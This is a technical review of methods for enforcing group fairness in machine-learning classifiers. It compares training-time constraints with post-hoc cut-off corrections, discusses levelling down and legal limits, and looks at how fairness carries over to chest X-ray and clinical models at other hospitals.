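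Refitting just the last layer can work only if the frozen features contain the information that the new layer needs. To check this, the researchers took a network that correctly classified only 27% of its worst group on the ordinary test images. They refitted its last layer on 428 images that showed only hair, and it then correctly classified at least 86% of every group on other hair-only images. The original network had therefore learned to recognise hair colour but gave it too little weight.

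The next table shows the average violation of equalised odds over 20 runs. The violation is the larger of two gaps, one in recognition rates and the other in false-alarm rates.

| Training method | CelebA, training | CelebA, test | UTKFace, test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on the whole network | 0.000 | 0.499 | 0.141 |
| Last layer only, no penalty or balancing | 0.308 | 0.327 | 0.152 |
| Last layer only, balanced data | 0.100 | 0.207 | 0.104 |
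| Last layer only, penalty | 0.177 | 0.153 | 0.140 |
| Last layer only, both | 0.031 | 0.107 | 0.026 |

The first row shows no violation in training but a large one on new images. Refitting the last layer with both the penalty and balanced data cut the CelebA violation by almost four-fifths, while accuracy fell from 91.4% to 89.2%. On UTKFace, where the task was to predict whether a person was over 35, the penalty did little without balanced data, and using both lowered accuracy from 80.4% to 78.1%.

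Balancing requires enough examples of the rarest group. For CelebA, Mao and colleagues used all 1,569 blond men in the training and validation sets. If a hospital's rarest group were 30 ill men, a set balanced across four groups of ill and healthy men and women could include only 120 patients.

### Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and CelebA

Worst-group training also loses its effect when a network fits every training label. Veldanda and colleagues report that the researchers who proposed the method for neural networks in 2020 noticed this and added weight decay and early stopping. The regularised version became a standard benchmark for later methods.

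The next table gives worst-group accuracies from *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (Jo, Kim and Chae, 2025). Every method except unconstrained training uses attribute labels as well as class labels.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CelebA, changed minority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained training | 62.6% | 47.7% | not tested |
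| Worst-group training (2020) | 90.6% | 89.3% | 59.8% |
| Last layer refitted on balanced data (2023) | 90.2% | 80.7% | 50.3% |
| Gradually expanding a balanced training set (2024) | 90.3% | 91.0% | 56.3% |
| Jo and colleagues (2025) | 90.8% | 90.4% | 72.1% |

Worst-group training improved results substantially in 2020, and later methods have added little on the original benchmarks. Part of the remaining error on Waterbirds arises because the dataset labels three landbird species as waterbirds. With corrected labels, worst-group training reached 94.1% and Jo and colleagues' method reached 95.1%.

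For the last column, Jo and colleagues trained only on blond men without glasses and tested on blond men with glasses. Worst-group accuracy fell by about 30 points for the three older methods. Giving a small group more weight increases the influence of its training examples but adds no information about what other members of the group look like. Jo and colleagues' method also trains the network to withstand small changes to each example's internal features, with larger changes allowed for smaller groups. Its worst-group accuracy fell by 18 points, so it reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

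In *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026) developed a method that does not need group labels, which may be missing. It gives more weight to held-out examples for which a trained network assigns the true label a low probability. It then finds the few directions in the network's features along which these examples vary most, and corrects the last layer only along those directions. Compared with unconstrained training, the method raised worst-group accuracy from 69.1% to 90.1% on Waterbirds and from 57.6% to 82.8% on CelebA. On CheXpert, worst-group accuracy rose from 41.7% to 75.3%, but average accuracy fell from 88.6% to 79.6%.

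When the researchers let the correction change the whole last layer instead, worst-group accuracy was only 82.0% on Waterbirds and 56.4% on CheXpert, so restricting the correction helped even within a single layer. The method still depends on the original network having learned useful features and on the held-out data containing the kinds of cases the network gets wrong.

Gourabathina and colleagues also prove that when a developer knows only some of the relevant groups, worst-group training can leave an omitted group worse off than ordinary training would, though this need not happen for every group. It did not happen to the worst group in their CheXpert tests. When developers knew only patients' race, worst-group training reached 69.6% for the worst combination of race and sex, compared with 41.7% for unconstrained training.

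### The pull towards the majority group

Demographic parity avoids the vanishing gap, but it can favour predictions suited to the larger group. Suppose there are 800 men, 30% of them positive, and 200 women, 10% of them positive. A perfect model would violate parity, which requires the same selection rate for both groups. Selecting 30% of each group produces 40 errors, all women wrongly selected, while selecting 10% of each produces 160 errors, all men wrongly rejected. Any rate in between also produces more than 40 errors, so training for the lowest average error leads to the men's rate.

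Lei, Gohari and Farnia (2024), in *On the Inductive Biases of Demographic Parity-based Fair Learning Algorithms*, prove a general version. If one group makes up a share 1/2 + δ of the data and training limits the parity violation to ε, the best model's selection rate in every group lies within

ε × (1 + 1/(2δ))

of the majority's true share of positives. With an 80% majority and ε = 0.03, this is 8 percentage points. With a 51% majority, the limit exceeds 100 points and has no effect. The basic theorem assumes that the features and the group determine the label exactly. It does not apply to equalised odds.

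Their experiments showed the same tendency. On the Adult data, with men making up 80% of the sample, they compared training without constraints, with a parity penalty, and with both the penalty and a correction.

| | Men predicted a high income | Women predicted a high income | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 26.0% | 7.7% | 85.1% |
| Parity penalty | 25.0% | 22.7% | 83.2% |
| Parity penalty with correction | 16.6% | 15.4% | 82.5% |

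The penalty closed most of the gap by changing the predictions for women. Whether this harms them depends on how the predictions are used, since a wrong "yes" may help a loan applicant but gives a patient a false alarm. The harm is clearer on CelebA, where the task was to predict gender and 80% of the sample was blond. The share of non-blond people the network classified as women rose from 57% to 99%, because most blond people in the dataset are women.

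The correction resembles worst-group training. It varies the weight of each group during training so that the model is prepared for the worst mix of groups within a set distance of the real one. On the Adult dataset, this moved both selection rates to a point between the original two. The correction changes how the errors caused by parity are shared between the groups, but does not remove them.

The correction also helped when Lei and colleagues simulated four organisations training a shared model without pooling their data. Women made up 80% of one organisation's records and 20% of the others'. For the first organisation, the shared model was about 75% accurate with parity training and 79% accurate with the correction, the same as a fair model the organisation trained alone.

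### Estimating a rate from 20 people

In a small dataset, a developer may have too few cases to tell whether a constraint has worked. Suppose a model truly recognises 80% of the ill people in a group, and the test data include 20 of them. The standard error of the measured rate is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 20) = 0.089

or about 9 percentage points. If the model finds 16 of the 20, a 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 58% to 92%.

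The gap between two such groups is even harder to measure, with a standard error of nearly 13 points. Even if the model's true detection rate is 80% for ill people in both groups, the measured gap will be 10 points or more about 55% of the time. Measuring the gap to within 5 points with 95% confidence requires about 490 ill people in each group. If a tenth of each group is ill, that requires testing about 4,900 people from each.

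This uncertainty affects the large benchmarks too. The CelebA test set has 19,962 images but only 180 of blond men. If a model does worst on this group and classifies 90% of it correctly, the standard error is 2.2 points, so the difference between 89.3% and 91.0% in the table above could be due to which men are in the test set. The error margins in such papers usually include only the variation from retraining the network.

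If a hospital has 40 ill people in its smaller group and trains a large network on all of them, the network can memorise them and the training gap disappears. Holding out 20 leaves half as many to train on, and one changed decision among those 20 moves the measured rate by 5 points. Cross-validation helps somewhat. The hospital trains several networks, leaving out a different part of the data each time, so that all 40 people contribute to the measurement. The standard error is then about 6 points, still too large to verify a 5-point tolerance.

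Some domain rules avoid this problem because they don't depend on an estimated group rate. Wang and Gupta's built-in monotonicity rule, for example, holds however small the training set is.

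## Comparisons with correction after training

Constrained training is worth the extra effort only if it achieves something that a simpler correction to the finished model cannot. The standard post-hoc correction, from Hardt and colleagues, keeps the model's scores and gives each group its own cut-off. To set the cut-offs, a developer needs a sample of people whose scores, groups and true labels are known.

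### Moving one cut-off

Suppose a hospital's model scores 100 women and 100 men for pneumonia and flags everyone who scores above 0.5.

| Score | Ill women | Healthy women | Ill men | Healthy men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.5 | 32 | 8 | 12 | 3 |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Below 0.3 | 4 | 46 | 4 | 71 |

The model flags 32 of 40 ill women (80%) but only 12 of 20 ill men (60%). Lowering the men's cut-off to 0.3 also flags the ten men in the middle row, four of whom are ill. The model then flags 16 of 20 ill men (80%), so equal opportunity holds, and nothing changes for the women. Total mistakes rise from 27 to 29 because the new cut-off correctly flags four more ill men but wrongly flags six healthy ones.

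Equalised odds also requires equal false-alarm rates, which are now 13% for women and 11% for men. No pair of cut-offs in this table equalises both rates, apart from flagging everyone or no one. The hospital could match the women's rates by raising the men's cut-off very slightly and randomly flagging about 3% of the men below it. It would still find 80% of ill men but would wrongly flag one or two more healthy men.

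Hardt and colleagues' general method sets two score cut-offs for a group where necessary. People above the higher cut-off always get a positive decision, people below the lower one never do, and a random draw decides for those in between. Equal opportunity doesn't need the random draw if scores vary continuously. Small, Sokol and colleagues (2023), in *Equalised Odds is not Equal Individual Odds*, object that a tiny difference in score can sharply change a person's chances, and that members of one group may be unable to get the odds offered to another. The random draw also ignores any useful information in the scores between the two cut-offs.

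Hardt and colleagues estimated what each criterion would cost a lender, using 301,536 American credit scores from 2003 with race as the sensitive attribute. A single cut-off for everyone kept 99.3% of the profit the lender would make by using the most profitable cut-off for each race. Equal opportunity kept 92.8%, equalised odds 80.2% and demographic parity 69.8%. Equalised odds was expensive because the lender had to judge every group as inaccurately as the group for which the scores worked worst. It also made loans slightly harder to get for people who would have repaid, whatever their race.

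### Practical differences

| | Training-time constraint | Post-hoc correction |
|---|---|---|
| What it can change | Learned features, scores and decisions | Decisions only |
| Cost | A new training run, often several | Usually seconds once the scores exist |
| Access needed | Training program and data | Scores, and a sample with groups and true labels |
| Group needed for each decision | No | Usually |
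| Revising the criterion | Train again | Recalculate the cut-offs |

Access to the model often determines whether fairness can be addressed during training or only afterward. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) notes that a vendor may retrain a model on its own schedule, or provide only its predictions. *Fairness Theatre* (2026) simulates this situation with data from a large Canadian college, testing six post-hoc methods on a replica of a vendor's early-warning system without inspecting or retraining it. Most of these methods still needed group labels and observed outcomes to set up, which a college may not have for every group.

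Some post-hoc methods don't need to know a person's group when making a decision. *CAFP* (2026) queries the model twice for each person, once per group, and averages the two predictions. If only the recorded group changes between the queries, averaging can't help when the model infers the group from an X-ray. *Operationalizing Fairness* (2026) describes a method that uses one cut-off for everyone. In the hospital example, lowering everyone's cut-off to 0.3 would find 80% of ill men but 90% of ill women, so half of the original gap would remain.

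A constrained model can still infer the group from other features. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) argue in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* that many methods implicitly have the same effect as setting a separate cut-off for each group. These methods change the decisions about the least certain cases in each group, because this narrows the gap with the least loss of accuracy.

### Shortcuts within a group

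Separate cut-offs for each group never change the order of scores within a group. Suppose a model relies on chest drains to recognise a collapsed lung. It gives a score of 0.3 to a patient with an untreated collapsed lung and 0.7 to a patient whose lung has recovered but who still has a drain. Any cut-off that flags the untreated patient also flags the recovered one, for both women and men. Separate cut-offs for patients with and without drains might help, but someone would first have to identify drains as the problem and record whether each patient has one.

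A shortcut based on the sensitive attribute itself can be easier to correct. In the pneumonia example with 1,000 patients, the most accurate classifier on the training data flags ambiguous images for women but not for men. Raising the women's cut-off until it excludes the ambiguous images gives exactly the rule that uses only the lungs. Makar and D'Amour's argument for a stable average loss also applies to this corrected rule, because the argument depends on the predictions and not on how the developer produced them.

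Adjusting cut-offs after training works only if the scores contain enough information about the lungs. If a network had learned only sex and gave every woman 0.8 and every man 0.05, no cut-off could separate ill patients from healthy ones within either sex. Equalised odds would then require decisions unrelated to the disease. A constraint during training could push the network to learn the signs of disease, so its potential advantage is greatest when the network would otherwise learn a shortcut in place of better features.

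Post-hoc correction also can't determine whether a score uses the attribute improperly. Hardt and colleagues show this with two artificial cases. In the first, the score combines a useful feature, such as a driving record, with something like the language spoken at home, which predicts the outcome only because it reveals the group. In the second, the score is a person's wealth, which directly affects the outcome but differs between groups. The labels, groups and scores have the same joint distribution in both cases, so equalised odds requires the same correction, even though it removes a proxy for the group in the first case and part of a real cause in the second. A training-time constraint based only on labels, groups and predictions has the same limitation.

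### Cruz and Hardt's comparison

*Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (Cruz and Hardt, 2023) tested whether any method of enforcing equalised odds does better than setting a separate cut-off for each group after training. Its five main tasks used answers to the 2018 American Community Survey, with race as the sensitive attribute.

| Task | Records | Training method with the most accurate scores |
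|---|---|---|
| Income | 1.6 million | Unconstrained |
| Health insurance coverage | 1.1 million | Unconstrained |
| Commuting time | 1.4 million | Removing correlations with race from the data |
| Employment | 2.3 million | Removing correlations with race from the data |
| Change of address | 0.6 million | Reductions method, grid version |

They ran each task once with the four largest racial groups and once with the two largest. An 11th evaluation used 49,075 records from a survey of medical care. They tested four ordinary kinds of model, alone and in combination with five fairness methods, two that change the data and three that constrain training. This gave 20 combinations. They trained each one 50 times with randomly chosen settings, which made 1,000 models per evaluation and 11,000 overall.

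Earlier comparisons were often unfair to post-hoc correction. Researchers usually applied it until error rates were exactly equal across groups, while allowing other methods to leave a gap. They also compared methods built on different underlying models, so one fairness method might have looked better only because its model produced better scores.

Cruz and Hardt reversed each method's constraint to deal with the different starting points. Suppose a constrained model is 80% accurate with a 5-point gap and an unconstrained one is 82% accurate with a 20-point gap, so neither is better on both measures. Cruz and Hardt would keep the constrained model's scores but choose the cut-off for each group that gives the highest accuracy, ignoring the gap, which they call *unprocessing*. If this raises the constrained model's accuracy to only 81%, the unconstrained model probably has better scores, and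 correcting it to a 5-point gap should give a more accurate model than the constrained one.

In each evaluation, the researchers selected the model with the highest accuracy after unprocessing and corrected it to a range of permitted gaps, in steps of one percentage point. The gap was the larger of the differences in recognition and false-alarm rates. They did both steps on validation data, then compared the corrected versions with all 1,000 original models on test data. In all 11 evaluations, post-hoc correction matched or beat every other method at every size of gap, within 95% confidence intervals.

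Correction after training was also much faster. Calculating the cut-offs usually took a few seconds, while the reductions method took ten to a hundred times as long to train as ordinary gradient-boosted trees, the most accurate type of model. FairGBM, one of the constrained methods, added relatively little time, though.

On three of the five main tasks, the most accurate scores came from a model trained with a fairness method, so such methods may sometimes improve the scores. Cruz and Hardt suggest that the extra computation may be one reason. But once a developer had good scores, enforcing equalised odds during training gave no further advantage. The evidence is weaker for the tests with two racial groups, because on two of those tasks the most accurate model had a gap below 1 percentage point before any correction, which left almost nothing to fix.

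### Why correcting good scores works

Hardt and colleagues had already proved that correcting the best possible scores gives the best classifier that satisfies equalised odds. If the scores are only close to the best possible, the extra loss is at most

2√2 × d

where each mistake costs at most 1. Here d measures how far the scores are from the best ones. It is the largest difference, for any cut-off and any combination of group and true label, between the shares of people whom the two sets of scores place above the cut-off. With d = 0.01, correction loses less than 0.03 compared with the best fair classifier. Gradient-boosted trees trained on hundreds of thousands of survey records probably come close to the best possible scores for those data.

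The proof also bears on Blum and Stangl's result about biased lending records. Sharma and Deshpande showed that equal opportunity recovers the right classifier in that case by shifting each group's cut-off. With enough data, a lender could therefore get the same classifier by training without a constraint and then applying equal opportunity to correct the cut-offs.

A large network that learns from a limited number of images is less likely to produce scores close to the best possible. Cruz and Hardt did not test images or text, but Veldanda and colleagues' experiment on blond hair gives some evidence that training can matter for such networks. They gave every network separate cut-offs for men and women, yet unconstrained training still led to more errors than MinDiff with early stopping, so correcting the finished networks did not make up for the difference in training.

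### Newer benchmarks and distribution shift

Kliachkin and colleagues' benchmark compares algorithms for constrained training of neural networks. The table shows test results, averaged over ten runs, for all six methods on the income task described earlier, which used 17,917 records from Oklahoma. For both violations, 0 is perfect.

| Training method | Error | Violation of equalised odds | Violation of demographic parity |
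|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 20.9% | 0.155 | 0.098 |
| Penalty | 21.1% | 0.141 | 0.091 |
| Switching subgradient | 21.2% | 0.168 | 0.103 |
| Stochastic Ghost | 23.9% | 0.123 | 0.086 |
| Augmented Lagrangian | 24.4% | 0.114 | 0.058 |
| Smoothed augmented Lagrangian | 22.3% | 0.108 | 0.083 |

The three algorithms that most reduced the violation of equalised odds also made the most mistakes. The benchmark's main experiments don't test whether these algorithms did better than post-hoc correction, which would require correcting the unconstrained network to the same level of violation and comparing the errors.

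In a second test, on data from Virginia, Kliachkin and colleagues limited the differences in loss between five groups defined by marital status. A penalty met every limit in training but eventually exceeded the one for divorced people on test data. The constrained algorithms performed about as well as the penalty overall and were less sensitive to their settings. The penalty's weight took a lot of work to tune, so hard constraints may be more convenient for a developer who has already decided to enforce fairness during training.

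These benchmarks mostly test models on the same kind of data they were trained on. Kliachkin and colleagues split the records from each state at random, as Cruz and Hardt did with the American Community Survey. Only the medical survey differed slightly, because the model was trained on two groups of respondents and tested on a later one. *Procedural Fairness via Group Counterfactual Explanation* (2026) includes both Hardt and colleagues' correction and the reductions method among its baselines, but uses five-fold cross-validation, which also takes training and test data from the same source.

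Such tests measure the trade-off between accuracy and fairness, not protection against shortcuts. A shortcut that holds throughout a dataset, like the rule that uses sex in the pneumonia example, improves accuracy on every random split, so removing it would appear in these benchmarks as accuracy lost to fairness. A better comparison would apply both approaches to the same biased data, then test them after the shortcut's link to the outcome had weakened or reversed. Makar and D'Amour ran such a test on several kinds of constrained training but not on separate cut-offs.

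### Levelling down

Both approaches can equalise groups by making one of them worse off. Suppose that, in the hospital example, 15 of the 40 women who scored above 0.5 were only just above it, and that eight of those 15 were ill. Raising the women's cut-off to exclude them would reduce the share of ill women the model finds from 80% to 60%, the same as for men. The model would then make 28 mistakes in total, one fewer than if the men's cut-off were lowered. A program that searches for the most accurate way to satisfy equal opportunity would raise the women's cut-off, although eight more ill women would go undiagnosed and no man would benefit.

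Philosophers call this *levelling down*. Mittelstadt and colleagues argue that fairness methods should impose such losses only when necessary to help someone else. They found a similar pattern when they applied the reductions method to the Adult census data, following the introductory example for Fairlearn, a popular fairness toolkit. Under each of three fairness criteria, the method improved the relevant rate for the disadvantaged group and worsened it for the advantaged one. They acknowledge that the experiment alone can't show that the loss was avoidable. Reports on fairness methods often hide such losses because they give only the gap between groups, not each group's rate.

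Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022), in *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, found that adding a fairness penalty when training large image networks on CelebA narrowed the gap between groups but lowered accuracy for every group, including the one where the network already did worst. Such a network has almost no gap on its training data for the penalty to reduce, but the penalty may still degrade the network in other ways, and a worse classifier can have a smaller gap. Zietlow and colleagues therefore recommend measuring worst-group accuracy. They also found that adding varied synthetic images for the worst-off group improved its accuracy.

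Levelling down can also happen outside image and census benchmarks. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) examined a system that Meta introduced under a legal settlement to make the audience for certain advertisements more balanced. The system improved the measures used to check compliance but raised advertisers' costs, so fewer people saw advertisements for opportunities. The settlement did not require the total number of views to stay the same.

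Some losses are unavoidable. If a hospital can offer only 50 follow-up scans, it can't offer more to men without offering fewer to women. *Resource-constrained Fairness* (2024) distinguishes such losses from levelling down. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that levelling down can be justified when it removes an unfair advantage or puts pressure on an institution. Their example is a county in Oregon that stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone until the courts decided whether same-sex couples could marry. They think such defences don't suit most uses of machine learning, especially medical ones, where finding fewer cancers in one group does nothing for another.

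Their alternative is to set a minimum rate for every group. In the hospital example, requiring the model to find at least 80% of ill people in each group would rule out the higher cut-off for women but keep the lower one for men. *OxonFair* (2024) describes a toolkit that can impose such minimums by adjusting cut-offs after training. Mittelstadt and colleagues used minimum selection rates on the Adult data to raise women's rate to match men's without lowering men's. For the same gap, however, minimum rates typically reduce accuracy more than ordinary parity constraints do. A model can reach any minimum recognition rate by flagging everyone, so a developer also has to limit false alarms.

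A method can require both equality and minimum rates. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) proposes requiring equality together with a baseline for each group, which prevents the method from achieving equality by making the better-off group worse off. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) points out that "levelling up" can mean several different criteria, so someone still has to decide which quantity needs a minimum.

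### The legal treatment of group cut-offs and sensitive data

In the United States, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers from adjusting scores or using different cut-offs on employment tests because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. This rules out the standard post-hoc correction for such tests, even if its purpose is to reduce discrimination. The provision does not mention constraints imposed during a test's development, so their legality is less clear. In lending, Regulation B generally prevents creditors from asking about an applicant's race or sex, with exceptions that include mortgages. A lender may therefore lack the group labels that both approaches need.

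EU law on equal treatment in employment defines less favourable treatment because of sex as direct discrimination but allows positive action, so a lower cut-off for one sex would need a specific justification. The General Data Protection Regulation restricts the use of special categories of data, which include ethnic origin and health but not sex or age. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, allows providers of high-risk systems to process these categories where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Providers must apply several safeguards and delete the data once they have corrected the bias or the retention period has ended. These conditions are easier to meet with a constraint that uses ethnic origin only during training than with a correction that needs it for every future decision.

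## Results from other hospitals and from deployed systems

A hospital that buys a diagnostic model needs to know whether the developer's fairness correction will still work on its own patients. Makar and D'Amour introduced an artificial link between sex and pneumonia and varied only that link, but two real hospitals can differ in their patients, their equipment and the way doctors record diagnoses, all at once.

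### Six collections of chest X-rays

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, tested corrections on X-rays from three countries. They trained most of their networks on MIMIC-CXR and kept the other five collections for testing.

| Collection | Place | Images | Enlarged heart | Collapsed lung | Aged 80 or over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
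| MIMIC-CXR | Boston | 357,167 | 14.9% | 3.4% | 15.1% |
| CheXpert | Stanford | 222,792 | 12.1% | 8.7% | 16.0% |
| NIH | Bethesda | 112,120 | 2.5% | 4.7% | 0.9% |
| SIIM | Bethesda | 11,582 | no label | 28.4% | 0.9% |
| PadChest | Alicante | 144,478 | 9.5% | 0.3% | 22.6% |
| VinDr | Hanoi | 6,354 | 22.6% | 0.7% | 5.1% |

The networks learned to detect an enlarged heart, a collapsed lung or fluid around the lungs, or to recognise an image with no findings. The sensitive attributes were age, sex, race, and sex and race combined. For each task and attribute, the researchers compared six training methods:

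- unconstrained training
- resampling, which gives under-represented groups more weight
- worst-group training
- an adversary that removes the attribute from the network's features
- an adversary that does this separately for each diagnosis
- averaging the network's parameters over the course of training, a general technique that does not target fairness

With 12 settings per method and three repeats, this made 3,456 networks.

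Yang and colleagues measured fairness by the error most likely to delay treatment. For a disease, this is the share of patients with the disease whom the network misses, and for "no finding" it is the share of ill patients the network calls healthy. The fairness gap is the difference in this rate between two large groups, such as patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 to 100.

Unconstrained networks had gaps of up to 30 percentage points between age groups. Making each disease equally common in every group of the test data narrowed some gaps, but significant ones remained, so differences in prevalence were only part of the cause.

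The researchers repeated the analysis on 6,800 eye photographs and 32,259 skin images. Unconstrained networks' miss rates for retinal damage differed by 43 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 60 to 80, but by only 3 points between the sexes. On skin images, the gaps were below 2 points. These tests used held-out images from the training collections, so the evidence on transfer to other hospitals comes only from X-rays.

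### What a network encodes and what it uses

Yang and colleagues measured how much a network encoded about an attribute by freezing its features and training a logistic regression to predict each patient's group from them. Networks that encoded more about the attribute generally had larger fairness gaps. The correlation was 0.82 for age on the "no finding" task and 0.59 for sex on the collapsed-lung task. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the networks used the attribute as a shortcut.

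Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, tested more directly whether classifiers use patient characteristics. They took features from six ready-made image models and removed the part that a linear formula could use to predict a characteristic. They then retrained a simple classifier on the remaining features to detect ten X-ray findings.

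| Attribute | AUROC for predicting the attribute | Fall in diagnostic AUROC after removing it |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.94 | less than 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.77 | 0.018 |

The classifiers relied most on attributes, such as heart failure, that were closely linked to the findings, even when other attributes were easier to recover. Removing heart failure, atrial fibrillation and age together lowered the AUROC by 0.026 but did not narrow the gaps between sexes or age groups.

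This method removes only linear information, and a small neural network could still recover sex from the remaining features with an AUROC of 0.97. Kim and colleagues also used only the Boston images and measured gaps in AUROC, while Yang and colleagues measured gaps in missed diagnoses. Kim and colleagues' results therefore don't contradict the earlier correlations, but they show that a high encoding score is weak evidence of a shortcut.

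### Corrections on the Boston data

On held-out images from MIMIC-CXR, unconstrained networks had a 20-point gap between the oldest and youngest patients in detecting an enlarged heart. Worst-group training and the adversary could close this gap while keeping a similar AUROC.

These results are much better than those of Cherepanova and colleagues, whose penalties hardly changed the gap between the sexes on CheXpert. One likely reason is that the age gap was larger, so there was more to correct. An adversary also acts on the network's features, so it can still have an effect when the training gap has vanished. Yang and colleagues also stopped training early, when the AUROC for the worst group stopped improving.

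The corrections had drawbacks. On the "no finding" task, networks with smaller fairness gaps tended to have larger differences in calibration between groups, with correlations of −0.85 for age, −0.73 for sex and −0.64 for race. Fairer networks also scored lower on F1 and average precision, two measures of how well they recognised the images.

### Fairness at other hospitals

Networks that diagnosed better in Boston also diagnosed better elsewhere, but fairness transferred less reliably. For each of the 16 combinations of task and attribute, Yang and colleagues calculated the correlation between a network's fairness gap in Boston and its gap on the external data. For fluid around the lungs and age, the correlation was 0.98, so a network that was fairer in Boston was almost always fairer elsewhere. For collapsed lungs and the combination of sex and race, it was −0.50, so networks that were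 fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. Five of the 16 correlations were negative, three were positive but below 0.5, and eight were 0.5 or higher.

A gap can appear at a new hospital even if there was none before, because the change may harm one group more than another:

new gap = old gap + change in women's error rate − change in men's error rate

An unconstrained network trained on CheXpert misclassified ill women and ill men as healthy at almost the same rate on that dataset. On MIMIC-CXR, this error rate was 3.9 percentage points higher for women and 0.8 points higher for men, leaving a gap of 3.2 points. A fairness constraint imposed at the first hospital controls only the gap at that hospital. Yang and colleagues found that, across the tasks and attributes they examined, the unequal effect of changing hospitals contributed significantly to the gap at the new hospital.

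### Choosing a network for another hospital

A developer often has to choose a network before seeing any data from the hospital that will use it. Yang and colleagues compared eight ways of choosing one using only the Boston data. They considered networks whose AUROC was no more than 5% below that of the best unconstrained network. On each external collection, they compared the gap of each chosen network with the smallest gap any available network achieved there.

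Across 42 combinations of dataset, task and attribute, the best approach was to choose the network whose features carried the least information about the attribute. On average, this gave smaller gaps on external data than choosing the network with the smallest gap in Boston. When the researchers instead picked one network for each training method, the method with an adversary that did not use the diagnosis had the smallest average gap on external data.

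The reported p-values, such as 10⁻⁹⁴, make this evidence look stronger than it is. Yang and colleagues used a rank-sum test, which cannot give a p-value below about 10⁻²⁴ with 42 results on each side. They probably applied the test to 1,000 resampled averages, in which case drawing more resamples would lower the p-value without adding evidence. The evidence on race is also limited. All eight comparisons that involve race come from one hospital, because CheXpert was the only external collection with race labels.

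It is surprising that the adversary that ignored the diagnosis succeeded, because removing an attribute completely enforces demographic parity, which conflicts with equal error rates. Parikh and colleagues suggest that such methods help because they remove the attribute only partly. In their CheXpert test on fluid in the lungs, an unconstrained network's features predicted sex with an AUROC of 0.98. Matching all women with all men lowered this to 0.62 and reduced the gap in error rates from 0.10 to 0.05. Parikh and colleagues recommend keeping only as much demographic information as accurate and fair prediction needs. They did not test their networks at another hospital, so their finding may explain Yang and colleagues' result but does not replicate it.

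Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, also doubt that removing attributes is a good general remedy. They prove limits on what it can achieve when the test data resemble the training data. From experiments on several kinds of medical data under distribution shift, they conclude that the validity of removing attributes depends on the causes of the bias.

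Whether a correction makes a model fairer also depends on the fairness measure. *Explainable AI for chest radiographs* describes a pneumonia detector corrected with balanced sampling and an adversary. The adversary alone reduced the AUROC gap between the sexes to 0.003, compared with 0.027 for balanced sampling alone. Combining the two reduced the excess of false alarms among women but widened the gap in the share of ill patients the model found, because men benefited more.

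### Why fairness fails to transfer

In *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022) trained a network on 12,024 cases from a remote dermatology service in two American states to recognise skin conditions. Its top three guesses included the correct condition about equally often in every age group, and the largest gap between groups was 1 percentage point. On 1,843 cases from Colombia, the largest gap was 13 points.

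Asiaee and Aryan proved that equalised odds carries over from one hospital to another if patients with the same diagnosis and group look alike in both. Makar and D'Amour's experiment met this condition because all the images came from one collection.

To find out what had changed, Schrouff and colleagues compared the two datasets one variable at a time. For example, they weighted the cases so that age and sex had the same distribution in both, then checked whether some skin conditions were still more common in one. The Colombian patients were older, and three conditions differed in frequency even after this adjustment. The images also differed among patients of the same age, sex and skin condition, so the requirement for equalised odds was not met.

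A second test used intensive-care records from one Boston hospital. The researchers trained a network on patients in general units to predict who would stay longer than three days, then tested it on patients in heart units. They used a post-hoc correction to equalise error rates between age groups in the general units.

| Accuracy gap between age groups | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
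| General units | 7 points | 0.8 points |
| Heart units | 7 points | 11.4 points |

Before the correction, patients aged 45 to 64 got relatively poor predictions in the general units but relatively good ones in the heart units. Helping this age group in the general units could therefore widen the gap in the heart units. The violation of equalised odds in the heart units also rose, from 0.05 to 0.16. A training-time constraint would have the same problem, because it would equalise error rates only for patients like those in the general units.

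Schrouff and colleagues recommend collecting some data early from the places where a model is likely to be used. Their checks can then show which variables have changed, though a small sample may miss important differences. *Bias Mitigation Across the Healthcare Artificial Intelligence Lifecycle* points out that even a successful test on another hospital's stored records is not a clinical trial. Once a model is in use, the patient population may change, and doctors may not trust the model's advice.

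### A production classifier at Google

*Putting Fairness Principles into Practice* describes a correction to a classifier in a Google product. The classifier estimated whether an item associated with a user broke the product's rules, and Google acted against items that scored above a cut-off. A false alarm therefore harmed an innocent user. Only a few users had shared their demographic details. Google could use these details for training and testing but not for live decisions, so it could not set a separate cut-off for each group.

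The paper compares false-alarm rates between groups, but these can differ even when the classifier treats equally difficult items the same, because one group may post more items that are hard to judge. Several human raters scored each item in a sample, and those with an average score close to the cut-off were considered borderline. Suppose that the classifier wrongly flags 2% of clearly permitted items and 20% of borderline permitted ones, whoever posted them. If 40% of one group's permitted items are borderline, its false-alarm rate is 9.2%. If only 10% of other users' permitted items are borderline, their rate is 3.8%.

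The paper's measure, *conditional equality*, compares the groups separately at each level of difficulty a:

gap = sum over a of pₐ × (false-alarm rate for the group at a − false-alarm rate for other users at a)

In the example, this gap is zero. The weights pₐ can be equal, or they can follow the mix of items in the group of concern, which better reflects that group's experience.

This measure relies on fair human ratings. If raters judged one group's permitted items too harshly, more of those items would look borderline, and the measure would not count the group's extra false alarms as unfair. The paper assumes that the ratings are unbiased and says that this was difficult to check.

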